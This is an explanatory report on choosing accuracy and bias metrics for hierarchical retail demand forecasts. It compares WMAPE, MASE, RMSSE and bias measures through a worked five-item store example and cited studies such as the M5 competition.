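# Choosing accuracy and bias metrics for hierarchical demand forecasts: WMAPE, MASE, RMSSE, mean forecast bias and Theil's bias compared

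## What is being scored when demand is forecast across a hierarchy?

Demand forecasting in retail means estimating how many units of a product customers will want to buy over a coming day, week or year. A supermarket chain makes these estimates for every item in every store, for its regional warehouses and for the company as a whole, and repeats them every day or week. To judge the forecasts, the chain compares them with actual sales and summarises the differences in one number, called a forecast metric. The many metrics in use favour different kinds of forecast, so they often rank the same two forecasts in opposite order.

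### Levels, and who uses them

A hierarchy is a set of sales series in which lower-level series sum to higher-level ones. *Forecasting hierarchies*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, starts with the example of a company with two distribution centres, one supplying two stores and the other three. Each centre's sales are the sum of its stores' sales, and the company's sales are the sum of the two centres' sales. Products form a second hierarchy, in which single items, or stock keeping units (SKUs), belong to brands, and brands belong to categories. Most items sell in many stores, so the two hierarchies cross, and a carton of milk sold in one shop counts towards both "dairy" and "northern region".

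The number of series in a hierarchy grows quickly. For the M5, a 2020 forecasting competition, Walmart released daily sales of 3,049 products in ten stores across three US states, or 30,490 item-store series. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes how the organisers added these up by store, state, department, category and combinations of them, giving 42,840 series on 12 levels, with a single company total at the top. This was a small sample of Walmart's full range, which has over a billion item-store combinations according to *Retail forecasting* (Fildes, Ma and Kolassa, 2018).

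Companies need all these levels because different decisions depend on different totals. The first three rows of the table below follow Kolassa's *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), and the last two follow Fildes and colleagues.

| Decision | Products | Place | Time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refilling shelves | item | store | day |
| Restocking a distribution centre | item | region | week |
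| Planning promotions | brand | whole chain | week |
| Setting a category budget | category | store, chain or market | week or month |
| Company finance | everything | whole chain | year |

A forecast can work well at one level of the hierarchy and badly at another. For example, an accurate forecast of total company demand doesn't help a store manager who has run out of strawberries.

When a company forecasts each level of a hierarchy separately, the forecasts generally don't add up the way past sales do. The item forecasts for a category, for example, will almost never sum to the category forecast. Forecasts are coherent when the lower levels add up exactly to the higher ones. Without coherence, stores may plan to order 900 crates from a warehouse whose own forecast is 800.

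The simplest way to get coherent forecasts is bottom-up, which means forecasting each item and adding the results. Top-down forecasting starts with the total and splits it by shares. A newer method, optimal reconciliation, forecasts every level separately and then adjusts all the forecasts so that they add up. In a simulated category of three items in *Forecasting hierarchies*, the bottom-up forecast missed the category total by an average of 340 units a month and the top-down forecast by 206. But top-down did worse on every item, and on the seasonal one it missed by an average of 150 units, compared with 65 for bottom-up. The M5 organisers let teams choose their method but accepted forecasts only for the 30,490 item-store series. They computed the other levels by addition, so every entry was coherent.

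Coherence is not always desirable. To cover demand in nine weeks out of ten, a distribution centre usually needs much less stock than the sum of what its stores would need for the same cover, because a busy week at one store is often a quiet week at another. Kolassa argues that single-number forecasts that minimise some popular metrics should not be expected to add up either.

At the bottom of the hierarchy, many series consist mostly of zeros. Forecasters call demand with many periods of no sales intermittent, and lumpy if the rare sales are also large. The textbook's chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* gives two reasons why retailers see more of it. They now store data in finer time steps, and an item with high weekly sales may have low daily sales and nearly always zero hourly sales. They also offer more variants of each product, each with a smaller share of the sales. Of 1,373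 household cleaning items at a UK retailer, Fildes and colleagues classed 861 as strongly intermittent in their daily sales. Most of the M5 series are intermittent too, according to the University of Nicosia's *M5 competition* page. This matters for scoring because the metrics' results differ most on intermittent series.

### Errors, accuracy and bias

In this report, a forecast error is the forecast minus the actual figure, so a positive error is always an over-forecast. If a store forecasts 10 units and sells 8, the error is +2. The textbook chapter *Error measures* uses this convention because it matches everyday intuition, but warns that many forecasters subtract the forecast from the actual figure, as statisticians usually do. The M5 scoring formula does too, but the order doesn't affect its score because it squares the error. A bias figure needs a stated convention because "minus 5%"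 means too little stock under one and too much under the other.

Even a good method can have an unlucky week, so forecasters summarise many errors to measure accuracy and bias separately. Accuracy is how large the errors are, whatever their direction. Bias is a persistent tendency to forecast too high or too low. The usual accuracy summaries are the mean absolute error (MAE), which averages the errors without their signs, the mean squared error (MSE), which averages their squares, and the square root of the MSE (RMSE). The average of the signed errors measures bias.

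A more accurate forecast can also be more biased. *Error measures* gives the example of a product whose monthly sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 is alternately one unit too high and one too low, so its mean error is zero and its MAE is 1. A second forecast alternates between 9.5 and 11.5, always half a unit below sales. Its mean error is −0.5 and its MAE is 0.5, so it is biased but has half the MAE of the first. The chapter does not say which forecast is better. That depends on which one leads to less surplus stock and fewer empty shelves, and neither mean error nor MAE measures this.

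### Testing on weeks the forecaster has not seen

Any method can be made to fit past sales, so a fair test needs a period that was not used to fit the method. Forecasters split the sales history in two, fit the method to the earlier part (the training data), and score its forecasts on the later part (the test or held-out period).

Testing a method from a single starting date is often not enough, because an outlier or a sudden shift in the level of sales may let a poor model beat a more appropriate one (Svetunkov, 2025, *Rolling Origin*). Forecasters can move the starting date forward and test again, which they call a rolling origin. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) describes the statistician's version. For example, a company might have 48 months of sales, a method that needs at least 36 months to forecast reliably, and an interest in forecasts three months ahead.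 It fits the method on months 1 to 36 and scores the forecast for month 39, then fits it on months 1 to 37 and scores the forecast for month 40, and so on up to month 48. This gives ten tests, each from a different starting date.

The M5 competition shows what can go wrong with a single test window. Teams had 1,913 days of sales to train on. For most of the competition, they could check their forecasts for the next 28 days against hidden sales data on a public leaderboard, but the final ranking used the 28 days after that. The organisers' best benchmark was beaten by 415 teams, and 672 would have beaten it if every team had picked the best of its own submissions. Makridakis and colleagues think misleading validation scores were probably why many teams did not choose their best submission. *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023) lists multiple test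 windows among the main issues in scoring a hierarchy, along with differences in scale, intermittency, forecast horizon and the decisions the forecast has to serve.

### Sales are not demand

The "actual" figures are records of sales, which can understate demand when a product runs out. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a store that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning after selling 100 units, although customers wanted 200. A forecast of 200 would have matched demand exactly, but a metric computed on sales would give it an error of +100.

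A model trained on such records forecasts too low, so the store orders too little and runs out again. Wang and colleagues measured this bias with data from Dingdong, a Chinese online grocer, whose records show hour by hour whether each fresh product was in stock. They trained a neural forecasting model on raw sales and scored it only on periods without stock-outs, where sales should equal demand. Its forecasts were 7.37% too low overall and 11.46% too low for fast sellers. When they first filled in the missing demand with an estimate, the overall bias was +0.57% with one estimation method and +2.58% with another. The correction was less reliable for slow sellers, where the second method changed the bias from −1.72% to +7.78%.

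Stock-outs can also inflate recorded sales. A shopper who finds one brand missing may buy another, and Fildes and colleagues note that the substitute's sales then overstate the demand for it. Zeros are the hardest to interpret, because a zero for a slow-selling item may mean that nobody wanted it or that none was in stock, and few datasets show which. The M5 data have no stock-out labels, so even the field's best-known benchmark scores forecasts of sales rather than demand. A retailer with stock records can at least exclude the affected days, as Wang and colleagues did.

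### Five metrics and one small store

Five metrics, in one line each:

- WMAPE (weighted mean absolute percentage error, also called WAPE) is total absolute error divided by total actual demand.
- MASE (mean absolute scaled error) is the MAE divided by the MAE, on the training data, of a naive forecast, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one.
- RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) is the square root of the MSE divided by the naive forecast's MSE on the training data.
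- MFB (mean forecast bias) is total forecast minus total actual demand, divided by total actual demand.
- Theil's bias proportion is the squared mean error divided by the MSE.

A made-up store with five items is small enough to score with all of them by hand. Item A is a cheap fast seller at a price of 2. Items B, C, D and E cost 20 each and sell rarely. Nothing ever runs out, so sales equal demand. The test period has four weeks:

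| Item | Price | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 40 | 44 | 36 | 40 | 160 |
| B | 20 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| C | 20 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| E | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Store | | 44 | 48 | 40 | 44 | 176 |

In the nine training weeks before the test, item A sold 40, 44, 40, 44, 40, 44, 40, 44 and 40 units. Each slow item sold 4 units every fourth week and nothing in between: B in weeks 2 and 6, C in weeks 3 and 7, D in weeks 4 and 8, and E in weeks 1, 5 and 9. The regular pattern keeps the arithmetic easy, but a forecaster who used it could predict every sale, so the timing must be treated as unpredictable.

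Two forecasts compete. Both give item A 40 units a week, and they differ only on the slow items. The mean forecast gives each slow item 1 unit a week, its long-run average. Croston's method, the industry standard for intermittent demand, arrives at the same figure by dividing the typical size of a sale (4 units) by the typical gap between sales (4 weeks). The zero forecast gives each slow item 0, which is what it sells in most weeks. Both forecasts are coherent, with store totals of 44 and 40 units a week. Their errors are:

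| Series | Forecast per week | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | both: 40 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | mean: 1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| B | zero: 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| C | mean: 1 | +1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| C | zero: 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| D | mean: 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | +1 | 0 |
| D | zero: 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| E | mean: 1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | 0 |
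| E | zero: 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Store | mean: 44 | 0 | −4 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| Store | zero: 40 | −4 | −8 | 0 | −4 | −16 |

For the slow items, the mean forecast is wrong in all sixteen item-weeks, while the zero forecast is exactly right in twelve. But the mean forecast adds up to 176 units over the four weeks, exactly what the store sold, while the zero forecast falls 16 short. Those 16 units are only 9% of the volume, but at 20 apiece they bring in 320, as much as all 160 units of item A. A buyer who followed the zero forecast would never order the slow items.

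## Which forecasts do absolute-error and squared-error metrics reward?

For a slow item in the example store, a forecast of zero has the lower MAE and a forecast of the mean has the lower MSE. Item B sold 4, 0, 0 and 0 units in the four test weeks. A forecast of the mean, 1 unit a week, has errors of −3, +1, +1 and +1, so its MAE is 1.5 and its MSE is 3. A forecast of 0 has a single error of −4, so its MAE is 1 and its MSE is 4. In the long run, the constant forecast with the lowest absolute error is the median of demand (the middle value when all outcomes are sorted by size), and the one with the lowest squared error is the mean.

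### Why the median and the mean win

Raising item B's forecast from 0 to 0.1 increases the absolute error by 0.1 in each of the three weeks without sales and reduces it by 0.1 in the week with a sale. Total absolute error therefore rises by 0.2, and each further increase of 0.1, up to a forecast of 4, adds another 0.2.

The same counting works for any item. Raising the forecast slightly reduces the absolute error in periods when demand is above the forecast and increases it by the same amount in periods when demand is below. Raising the forecast therefore lowers the MAE only while demand is above it in more than half of the periods, so the MAE is lowest at the median. As a forecast x rises, the expected absolute error changes at the rate P(Y < x) − P(Y > x), where Y is demand. That rate is zero when demand is equally likely to fall on either side of x. The size of a rare sale doesn't change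 the median, so zero would still have the lowest MAE if item B had sold 400 units in its one good week.

Squared error takes the size into account. A small rise in the forecast changes each squared error by an amount proportional to the error itself, so the total stops falling when the errors sum to zero. For item B this happens at 1 unit a week, where one error of −3 balances three errors of +1. The general formula is

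E(x − Y)² = Var(Y) + (x − E(Y))²

The first term is the variance of demand, which a constant forecast cannot change. The second is the squared distance between the forecast and mean demand, which is zero only when the forecast equals the mean. Item B has a variance of 3 and a mean of 1, so a constant forecast x has an MSE of 3 + (x − 1)². Its MAE is 1 + x/2 for x between 0 and 4.

| Forecast for item B | MAE | MSE |
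|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 12 |

The divisors in WMAPE and MASE don't depend on the forecast being scored, so for a single item both metrics rank forecasts exactly as MAE does and reward the median. Similarly, RMSSE ranks them as MSE does and rewards the mean.

The square root causes trouble when a team averages RMSSE over many items with short test periods. If the test covers one period, the root of the squared error is the absolute error, and the average rewards the median again. Suppose each slow item had an independent one-in-four chance of selling 4 units in any week. Over four test weeks, the expected RMSE would be 1.62 for the zero forecast and 1.65 for the mean forecast, so the zero forecast would score slightly better. Over eight weeks, the figures would be 1.84 and 1.69, so the mean forecast would score better. Average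 RMSSE reliably favors the mean forecast only if the test period is long enough for a slow item to sell more than once or so.

### Skewed demand, and demand that isn't

The conflict also arises when sales are never zero. Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*, simulate sales from a lognormal distribution, so the logarithm of sales is normally distributed. Sales have a long upper tail of very good periods, which raises the mean above the median. With a log-mean μ of 5 and a log-variance σ² of 0.25, median sales are exp(μ) = 148.4 and mean sales are exp(μ + σ²/2) = 168.2.

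A third metric, the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), rewards a lower forecast still. It divides each absolute error by that period's actual sales before averaging, so an error counts for more when sales are low. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that the best forecast under this metric is the median of a reweighted distribution, in which each outcome y has its probability multiplied by 1/y. For lognormal sales, the reweighting lowers μ by σ², and the best forecast is exp(μ − σ²) = 115.6. The expected scores of all three forecasts follow from the lognormal formulas:

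| Forecast | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 168.2 (mean) | 66.4 | **89.6** | 50.5% |
| 148.4 (median) | **64.4** | 91.8 | 43.4% |
| 115.6 (lowest MAPE) | 70.6 | 103.9 | **38.3%** |

Forecasting the median instead of the mean improves the MAE by only 3% but lowers the forecast by 12%. A team that chooses forecasts by MAE can therefore end up well below mean sales in exchange for a small reduction in error. Choosing by MAPE puts the forecast 31% below mean sales.

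A die gives a quick check of the MAPE result. The average roll is 3.5, but *Error measures* reports that always forecasting 3.5 gives a MAPE of 71%, while always forecasting 2 gives 52%. The difference comes from the roll of one, for which a forecast of 3.5 is 250% too high. MAPE is undefined for slow items, since it would divide by zero.

When demand is symmetric, so that highs and lows of the same size are equally likely, the mean and the median coincide and MAE and MSE reward the same forecast. Item A, for example, has a mean and a median of 40. Many fast sellers have nearly symmetric demand. A common model for unit sales is the Poisson distribution, which describes purchases that arrive independently at a steady rate. Its mean and median always differ by less than one unit. That gap is trivial for an item that sells 40 a week, but for an item that sells 0.6 a week it is as large as the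 mean itself. *Error measures* shows Poisson demand with means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6, and the median is zero in all three cases, as it is for any Poisson item with a mean below about 0.69.

But demand can be badly skewed even at high volume, as with the lognormal item, which sells 168 units on average. Promotions and holidays skew real sales. More (2022), in *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models*, describes the sales of Amazon's own devices as heavily skewed by Black Friday, Prime Day and Christmas.

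### A forecast of what?

Which forecast is most accurate can depend on the metric. Gneiting illustrates this with a simulated asset whose value fluctuates sharply from day to day. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" without this knowledge forecasts 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the statistician has the lower MSE (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist has the lower MAE (0.96 against 0.97) and a MAPE about eighteen times lower.

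The statistician loses on MAE because nobody specified which property of demand to forecast. Gneiting adds a fourth forecaster who has the same knowledge but is told the metric in advance. Under MAE this forecaster reports the median and scores 0.86, well ahead of the pessimist, so knowledge does help once the forecaster knows what to report. Gneiting concludes that asking for "some" forecast and then scoring it with "some" metric "is not a meaningful endeavor". The company can instead announce the metric beforehand, or it can name the property it wants, such as the mean or a quantile, and use a metric that is consistent for that property. A metric is consistent for a property if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting that property of the demand distribution they believe in.

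Few companies seem to have used metrics that reward forecasting the mean. Gneiting collects four surveys of business practice. In the most recent, from 2007, 44% of respondents used absolute percentage errors, 36% absolute errors and 9% squared errors. Most respondents therefore used metrics that favour forecasts below the mean when demand has a long upper tail.

Stephan Kolassa, a forecaster who writes mainly about retail, has made this point about sales data. His commentary on the M4 forecasting competition, *Why the "best" point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (Kolassa, 2020), explains it. Li, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-based intermittent demand forecast combinations*, take from that commentary the strict rule that nobody should apply different measures to a single point forecast. *Error measures* suggests looking at several metrics, as long as the reader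 remembers that they reward different forecasts. This more relaxed rule seems right for monitoring, where a second metric may reveal a problem that the first one hides. The strict rule is right for targets, because MAE and RMSE reward different forecasts when demand is skewed, and a team told to lower both would be aiming one forecast at two different values.

Hierarchies add another reason to prefer the mean, because means add up and medians usually don't. Each slow item in the example store has a median of 0, so the four medians sum to 0. But together the four items sell 4 units every week, so the median of their total is 4. Their means are 1 each and sum to 4. Kolassa (2022) therefore concludes that a company should score coherent forecasts with squared errors, and may use MAE or MASE only if demand is symmetric, which daily sales of one item in one store are not. This contradicts one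 of the recommendations in Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes's paper on evaluating hierarchies, but Kolassa's arithmetic is hard to fault. A metric that rewards forecasts that don't add up is an odd choice when store and warehouse plans have to match.

Squared error is sensitive to outliers, however, which is a real drawback. *Error measures* shows this with its product whose sales alternate between 10 and 12. The forecast that was always half a unit too low beat the flat one on both MSE and MAE. The chapter then changes one month's sales from 10 to 20. The low forecast still has the better MAE, at 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast now has the better MSE, at 9 against 11.25. One unusual month out of ten has reversed the MSE ranking. A retailer's choice of method should not depend on that month if the 20 is a data entry error, but perhaps should if it is a Christmas peak.

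The Huber loss is one compromise between absolute and squared error. It squares small errors but counts errors beyond a threshold only in proportion to their size, which makes it more robust than squared error. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) covers a family of such losses whose limiting cases are the scores for quantiles and for the mean. For item B with a threshold of 1.5 units, the best forecast is 0.5 units a week, halfway between the median and the mean, but a buyer may find that number hard to interpret.

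### Do the metrics disagree in practice?

Some evidence suggests that the choice of metric matters less than the theory implies. Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) write in *ModelRadar* that most metrics rank the same forecasting model best once the sample is large enough, citing two earlier studies. The most direct study of the question is *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, in which Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021) compared the usual measures in a large empirical test. They found only small discrepancies in how the measures ranked forecasting methods, and the discrepancies were especially small between measures of the same type, such as two scaled errors.

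That result deserves some weight, but the type of data is decisive for a retailer, and the paper's abstract describes the study only as large-scale, with no mention of intermittent demand. According to the abstract, the comparison is also based on average ranks. Ranks give the order of the methods but not the size of the differences between them, and averaging ranks over many series can hide a conflict that affects only the slow-moving ones.

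Older forecasting competitions give similar results, with one exception. In *Forecasting in social settings*, Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) scored a set of methods on data from three competitions using MAPE, MASE and symmetric MAPE. FFORMA, which combines several forecasts, was best on every measure for two of the competitions and on all but MAPE for the third. But simple exponential smoothing, an average that gives recent periods more weight, was competitive on both percentage measures for two of the datasets and did poorly on MASE. All three metrics use absolute errors, so the comparison cannot show whether absolute-error and squared-error metrics agree.

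A larger sample can't remove that conflict either, because more data make each score more precise without changing which forecast it rewards. If item B kept its pattern for a thousand weeks, the zero forecast would still have an MAE of 1 against 1.5, and an MSE of 4 against 3. When the metrics do agree on large samples, it is probably because the methods tested differ in ways that every metric rewards, such as catching a trend or seasonal pattern, and because none of them is a zero forecast.

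Two tests from 2026 used data closer to the bottom of a retail hierarchy. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, scored 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of a marketplace for technicians. Their series are spiky, and they publish both RMSSE and MASE for every method. The correlation between the two rankings, calculated from those scores, is about 0.9, and the bottom of the table hardly changes. The middle does:

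| Method | Rank on RMSSE | Rank on MASE |
|---|---|---|
| TSB (Croston variant) | 9 | 14 |
| Croston SBA (Croston variant) | 12 | 16 |
| Croston | 13 | 17 |
| Median-12 | 11 | 8 |
| Chronos-Bolt (pretrained model) | 15 | 9 |

The three methods that estimate average demand lose four or five places on MASE, and the one with "median" in its name gains three. This is the pattern that the theory predicts. It's only a handful of methods, and other causes may contribute, but a correlation of 0.9 clearly leaves room for the wrong choice between two particular candidates. (The level of the hierarchy mattered far more than the metric. On M5 data, Islam and Mohammed's baseline method came first for the total and last for single series.)

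In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 methods on military-style spare parts with no demand in 70% of months. The methods with the lowest MASE forecast total demand about right or too low. Croston's method ranked 35th, and methods designed for intermittent demand tended to over-forecast in periods with no demand. Absolute error rewards forecasting the median, but that may not fully explain these results. Squared error also penalizes over-forecasting, and their version of MASE scores total demand over six months, which is zero much less often than demand in one month.

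Neither dataset consists of daily sales per item and store, where zeros are common and the median is often exactly zero. The agreement found on large samples is reassuring for categories and fast sellers, but for slow items a team should assume that the metrics disagree until a test on its own data shows otherwise. A simple test is to add a zero forecast to the candidates and rank them all by the metric. If the zero forecast ranks near the top, the metric is unsuitable for choosing a forecast of average demand.

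### Training on the loss that will be scored

Most forecasting models learn by minimising some error on past data, called the training loss. The first remedy is to make the training loss match the metric. A model that minimises squared error learns to forecast the mean, and one that minimises absolute error learns to forecast the median. If a team trains only one of several methods on absolute error, comparing them on MAE is unfair to the rest. The winner may model demand no better than the others and score best only because it is the only one trained to forecast the median.

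R-bloggers' *Are you sure you're precise?* (2019) points out that evaluation affects the forecasts, because choosing the model with the lowest MAE means choosing the one closest to the median. Even if ten models are all trained on squared error, the selected forecasts will drift towards the median if a manager keeps picking the model with the lowest MAE for each item. Li and colleagues combine forecasts from several methods, using weights learned by minimising the same measure that will score the result. For single-number forecasts they chose RMSSE, citing Kolassa's objection to absolute errors.

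Transforming the data can also cause a mismatch. Analysts often train on the logarithm of sales to reduce the influence of large peaks, then convert the forecasts back to units. In Amazon's device forecasts, More found that this approach produced persistently low forecasts, whatever the type of model. The lognormal example shows why. A model trained on squared error learns the mean of log sales, which is 5. Converting that back to units gives exp(5), or 148.4, which is the median of sales rather than the higher mean, even though the model was never trained on absolute error.

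One correction is to multiply the converted forecast by a factor estimated from past errors. In the lognormal example the right factor is exp(0.125), or 1.133, which turns 148.4 back into 168.2. More's factor varied with the size of the forecast, since the largest sales needed the largest correction. For one model this removed most of the bias and also cut the WMAPE at 12 weeks ahead from 39% to 25%. In theory, moving from the median to the mean should raise absolute error slightly. The WMAPE probably fell because Amazon usually monitors these forecasts by region and type of device. At that level many small under-forecasts add up to a large one, and removing them helps on any metric.

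The other route is to train on actual sales with a loss that suits them. More found that squared error performed poorly there because of the skew, and got the best results on untransformed sales with Tweedie losses, a family that includes the losses for normal, Poisson and gamma distributions. Forecasting the mean also minimizes these losses, but they penalize errors less where sales are higher. A retailer that wants to forecast the mean can therefore use one without the penalty on peak days that makes squared error so volatile.

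### Forecasting the whole distribution

The second remedy is to forecast the probability of each possible sales figure instead of a single number. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, argues that single-number forecasts are not sufficient for series with low counts and that retailers need these probabilities. For item B, the forecast would be a 75% chance of 0 units and a 25% chance of 4. Without choosing one number in advance, a retailer could then use the mean of 1 for the budget, the median of 0 for a forecast scored by MAE, and a high quantile, such as the 90% quantile of 4, for ordering stock.

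Quantiles and full distributions are harder to score than single-number forecasts. A quantile is scored with the pinball loss, which weights forecasts that are too high and too low differently. For the median the two weights are equal, and the loss is half the absolute error. To score a complete distribution, statisticians use proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the probabilities they believe. *Error measures* calls these rules highly abstract and very hard to interpret, and Kolassa (2022) adds that methods for scoring the joint distribution of many series, which a full hierarchy would need, are still at an early stage. Most planners could explain a WMAPE of 14% in a meeting, but not an energy score. Many retailers will keep forecasting a single number, and the mean is then the natural default for a hierarchy, with a squared-error metric to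 choose it.

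## What does WMAPE measure, and where does it mislead?

WMAPE is the total absolute error over a test set as a share of total sales. With F for the forecast and A for actual sales, and both sums running over every item and period in the test,

WMAPE = Σ|F − A| / ΣA

In the example store, the mean forecast misses by 8 units on item A and by 6 on each of the four slow items, for a total of 32. The store sold 176 units, so the WMAPE is 18.2%. The zero forecast also misses by 8 on item A but by only 4 on each slow item, for a total of 24 units and a WMAPE of 13.6%. It scores better because the median minimizes absolute error.

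WMAPE is also called WAPE, "normalised MAE" and the "MAD/mean ratio" (MAD, the mean absolute deviation, here means the same as MAE). The last two names describe the formula after both sums are divided by the number of observations, which gives MAE over mean sales. In *Cross-Temporal Forecast Reconciliation at Digital Platforms with Machine Learning*, Rombouts, Ternes and Wilms (2024) credit the ratio to a 2006 article by Hoover.

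On a fixed test set, whether of one item or many, WMAPE ranks forecasts exactly as total absolute error does. The percentage only makes the number easier to read, but it can make very different errors look comparable. In *FARE*, Gu, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran the same pretrained model, Chronos-2, on two retail datasets. On Favorita, which has one series per store and product category, it missed by 73 units a day, with a WAPE of 15%. On the M5 item-store series, it missed by 0.9 units a day, with a WAPE of 68%. These figures don't show which dataset the model forecast better.

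### Why WMAPE replaced MAPE

Surveys show that MAPE, the average of each period's percentage error, is the most widely used accuracy measure in business (Tofallis, *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*). A single period without sales makes it infinite or undefined (Hyndman, 2006, *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand*). *Fashion Retail* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a study from the Indian online shop Myntra, gives an example of three items that sell 0, 5 and 10 units against forecasts of 1, 10 and 10. The MAPE is infinite, while the WMAPE is 6/15, or 40%.

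Some analysts try to fix MAPE by leaving out the periods without sales, but this makes it worse. Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty*, a blog post from a vendor of retail forecasting software, simulates an item that sells once in ten days on average. When the days without sales are excluded, the forecast with the lowest MAPE is 1 unit every day, which is ten times actual demand but has a MAPE of only 2.5%. In the example store, forecasting 4 units every week for each slow item would give a MAPE of 0%, and a buyer who followed that forecast would order four times what the store sells. MAPE is biased towards low forecasts for fast sellers, but for slow sellers scored without their zeros it is biased towards high ones, sometimes by a very large margin.

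MAPE also gives a tiny sale as much weight as a large one. In another example, Blue Yonder forecasts 7.2 apples, 91.8 bottles of water and 1.9 cans of tuna, and the shop sells 9, 108 and 1. The percentage errors are 20%, 15% and 90%, for a MAPE of 42%, although the tuna forecast was off by less than one can. The WMAPE is the total error of 18.9 units divided by the 118 units sold, or 16%.

Kolassa and Schütz (2007), in *Advantages of the MAD/Mean Ratio over the MAPE*, argued for switching from MAPE to the ratio. Their abstract lists advantages including suitability for intermittent and near-zero demand and "absence of bias in method selection". The last claim overstates the benefit: the ratio avoids MAPE's particular bias, but the zero forecast still has the lowest ratio in the example store.

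WMAPE is now a standard choice in retail research. *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting* (2026) drops MAPE from its M5 tests because the data contain zeros, and reports WAPE instead. *Automobile demand forecasting* (2025) uses RMSSE to compare models within a level of the hierarchy and WMAPE to compare across levels. Yang, Gu and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) use WMAPE as the primary metric in *ReasonCast* because it relates total error to realised demand and gives more weight to high volumes.

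### Pooled or averaged

The "weighted" in the name refers to a second way of writing the formula. An item's own WMAPE is its total error over its total sales. Weighting each item's figure by its share of sales and adding up gives the pooled WMAPE again, because the item's sales cancel. *Demand Transfer Estimation at Scale via Restricted Logit Modeling* (2026) defines the metric in this form. A simple average, which gives every item the same weight, produces a very different number:

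| | Item A | Each slow item | Pooled | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast | 5% | 150% | 18.2% | 121% |
| Zero forecast | 5% | 100% | 13.6% | 81% |
| Weight in the pooled figure | 91% | 2.3% | | |
| Weight in the simple average | 20% | 20% | | |

Both numbers are called WMAPE and start from the same formula for a single series. They differ only in the last step, which papers and dashboards often don't describe.

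Rombouts and colleagues compute a WAPE for each delivery area of a courier platform, take a simple average across areas, and commend the metric for emphasising items with larger demand. It does so within each area, where busy half-hours count for more than quiet ones. But the simple average gives all 117 London areas equal weight, so Romford counts no more than Westminster despite having about 20 times its volume.

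WMAPE and MAE can rank two models differently when the scores are averaged instead of pooled. For categories that hardly react to big sales events, Yang and colleagues report a lower WMAPE for their system than for a rival model, PatchTST (9.71% against 9.91%), but a higher MAE (215.6 against 214.3). Pooled scores over the same observations can't disagree like this, because WMAPE divides a model's total absolute error by total demand, MAE divides it by the number of observations, and neither divisor depends on the model. The paper's formulas are pooled, but the published numbers are probably averages over several test windows.

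Kazemzadeh and Naderi (2026), in *Phorecaster 365*, a design for pharmaceutical sales forecasting, ask for two separate summaries. An average across series describes the typical series, while pooled WAPE describes total error relative to total volume. That seems right, but a single item can distort the simple average. An item that sells one unit against a forecast of 10 has an error of 900%, which adds nine percentage points to the average for a range of a hundred items.

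An item that sells nothing in the test period has no WMAPE of its own, but the pooled formula still counts the units forecast for it as error. Code that calculates each item's percentage error before weighting it has to multiply an infinite error by a weight of zero. Dropping the item to get around this also omits its forecast error from the total. Summing errors and sales across all items before dividing avoids the problem.

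### Forecasts that are too high, and items too small to notice

Forecasts can't go below zero, so the worst possible under-forecast is zero, which gives a WMAPE of 100%. The error from an over-forecast has no upper limit. If an item sells 100 units, a forecast of 50 gives a WMAPE of 50%, a forecast of 200 gives 100%, and a forecast of 500 gives 400%.

Singh and colleagues accept this asymmetry on the grounds that a surplus unit usually costs a fashion retailer much more than a missed sale. But WMAPE adds the same amount to the score for ten units too many as for ten too few. The asymmetry arises only because a forecast can exceed demand by any amount but can't fall short by more than the demand itself. A retailer whose surplus stock costs more than its missed sales needs a metric that gives more weight to over-forecasts.

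Forecasting zero for everything gives a WMAPE of exactly 100% on any data, so a forecast with a WMAPE above 100% is worse, on this metric, than forecasting no sales. Such a forecast isn't necessarily bad, since the mean forecast scores 150% on the slow items but gets their total exactly right. A company that reports accuracy as 100% minus WMAPE would report an accuracy of −50% for those items.

The pooled figure almost completely hides those items. The zero forecast's 13.6% looks respectable, even though it predicts that four of the store's five products will never sell. Item A makes up 91% of the units and therefore 91% of the weight. The slow items bring in half the revenue but get only 9% of the weight. A team under pressure to improve the pooled WMAPE will work on item A, because a one-point improvement in that item's own WMAPE lowers the pooled figure forty times as much as a one-point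 improvement in item B's.

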